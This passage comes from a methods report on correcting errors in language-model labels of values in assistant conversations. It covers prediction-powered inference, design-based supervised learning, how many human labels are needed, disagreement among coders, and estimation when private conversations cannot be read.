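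Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the predicted label, Y is the expert's label, π is the chance that the text was selected for expert coding, and R is 1 if an expert coded it and 0 otherwise. In the example, about 49% of the conversations that the model marked contain the value, so each marked conversation has a ĝ of 0.49. If no expert coded the conversation, its score stays at 0.49. With 500 of 10,000 conversations coded, π is 0.05, so an expert's "yes" gives 0.49 + 20 × 0.51 = 10.69 and a "no" gives 0.49 − 20 × 0.49 = −9.31. The average of the scores across all conversations estimates the true rate, although a single conversation's score has no meaning by itself. The scores can also replace the labels in a regression that compares assistants or languages.

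Egami and colleagues tried this with 100 expert labels per dataset. On texts about misinformation, an older model was 78% accurate. Estimates from its uncorrected labels missed the true rate by 9 points, and their 95% confidence intervals contained it less than 1% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for estimates from the 100 expert labels alone. On texts about toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, the corrected estimates barely improved on those from the expert labels alone.

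### How many human labels

The number depends on how rare the value is, how accurate the model is and how small a difference matters. The table shows the 95% margins of error for the example with 500 human labels, calculated from the standard formulas.

| Method | Margin around 5% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±1.5 points |
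| Design-based supervised learning, simple random sample | ±1.5 points |
| Design-based supervised learning, 200 conversations the model marked and 300 it did not | ±1.0 point |

The basic method does worse than human labels alone here because the model makes slightly more errors than there are real cases. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's labels according to how informative they are. In this example, the weight is just under one half. Oversampling the conversations that the model marked helps even more, because most of the uncertainty is in those conversations. But a team that checks only those conversations would never find the cases the model missed.

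Comparing assistants takes more human labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 5% for one assistant and 7% for another, a team would need a simple random sample of about 1,200 human-coded conversations per assistant if it also used the model's labels, or about 2,200 if it didn't. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning sample sizes, and warns that researchers who treat the model's labels as correct will collect too few human labels.

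In Angelopoulos and colleagues' six applications, from protein structure to income data, their method needed 15% to 60% fewer human labels to reach a conclusion. The largest saving was from 799 labels to 316. Other tests give mixed results. *LUCID* (2026), which analysed labels for reasoning steps, found that with 200 expert labels, design-based supervised learning had less than a seventh of the error of using the expert labels alone, but with about 1,200 the errors were equal. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that the method's performance varied by dataset, but found no property of the data that predicted it.

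Baumann and colleagues found corrections less useful. In their tests, 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 38%. Corrections lowered this rate, in one case to the intended 5%, but they missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mix did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%. A correction makes the estimate of uncertainty accurate, but it can't add information that is missing from both a small human sample and a weak model's labels.

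### When the human labels disagree

Both methods assume the human labels are correct, so they adjust the model's results towards the coders' judgements, right or wrong. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated coders who made errors, especially on difficult texts. The true effect in their regression was 1. Standard correction using two coders' combined labels underestimated it by 0.41 to 0.85, and in 1,000 simulations per scenario, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Combining the labels didn't help because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same texts. Estimates of the overall rate were off by less than one percentage point, but their confidence intervals were still too narrow.

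Chew and Williams propose having an expert decide the correct labels for a random subset of the human-coded sample, including some texts on which the coders agree. They use the expert's labels to correct for the coders' errors, then use the corrected human labels to correct for the model's errors. On about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, this reduced the error in one regression coefficient from 0.33 to 0.01. They measured that error against labels from a separate panel of coders, so the test shows that the method can recover the panel's view, but not that the panel was right.

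Coders sometimes disagree about values without any of them being wrong. If they are split over whether "Only you can decide" shows respect for the payroll clerk's autonomy, an expert can choose a reading, but no formula can show that that reading is correct. The corrected figure estimates how often that expert would find the value. A team can repeat the correction with each coder's labels in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

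### When people can't read the conversations

Egami and colleagues' method requires every text to have some chance of being coded by a person. Systems such as Clio are designed to keep researchers from reading private conversations, so outside coders can't see them. A company's authorised staff could code a random sample and publish only the counts, if its privacy rules allow this. That would meet the sampling requirement, though outsiders would have to trust the coding.

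Conversations that users have agreed to share, such as the 80 in Huang and colleagues' human check, are not a random sample, because conversations that nobody submitted had no chance of being chosen. Public collections such as WildChat also contain a different assistant's replies, often from an earlier period.

Such conversations are still useful for finding faults in a codebook, measuring how much people agree and checking whether a model understands the definitions. They can also provide estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity for the Rogan–Gladen correction. That correction still works if a value is more common in the private data, as long as the model's error rates are the same in both datasets. Prediction-powered inference is less safe here because it subtracts the model's overcount in the public data, and that overcount changes with how common the value is.

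It is hard to check whether error rates measured on public conversations also hold for private ones, and a small difference can make the corrected rate wrong. If the true rate is 5% and the model's specificity is 0.97 on private conversations but 0.95 on public ones, the model's labels give a rate of 7.35%, which the correction changes to 2.8%. Researchers can at least measure the error rates separately by topic, language and length in the public data. If the error rates vary, weighting the public conversations to match the private mix will help with those features, but not with others, such as how openly people write when they expect no one to read it.

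In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose a way to correct for labelling errors without human labels. Their method combines labels from at least three models and infers each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that the models' errors are independent, given the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. They suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts to make this assumption more plausible, and they provide tests that can reveal some violations.

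The assumption is doubtful for values because models often make the same mistakes. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, for example, models labelled universalism as benevolence. If the measured features don't explain a shared error like this, the method can count it as agreement on the right answer. Before relying on the method for private conversations, a team could use public conversations that people have coded to check how common such errors are.
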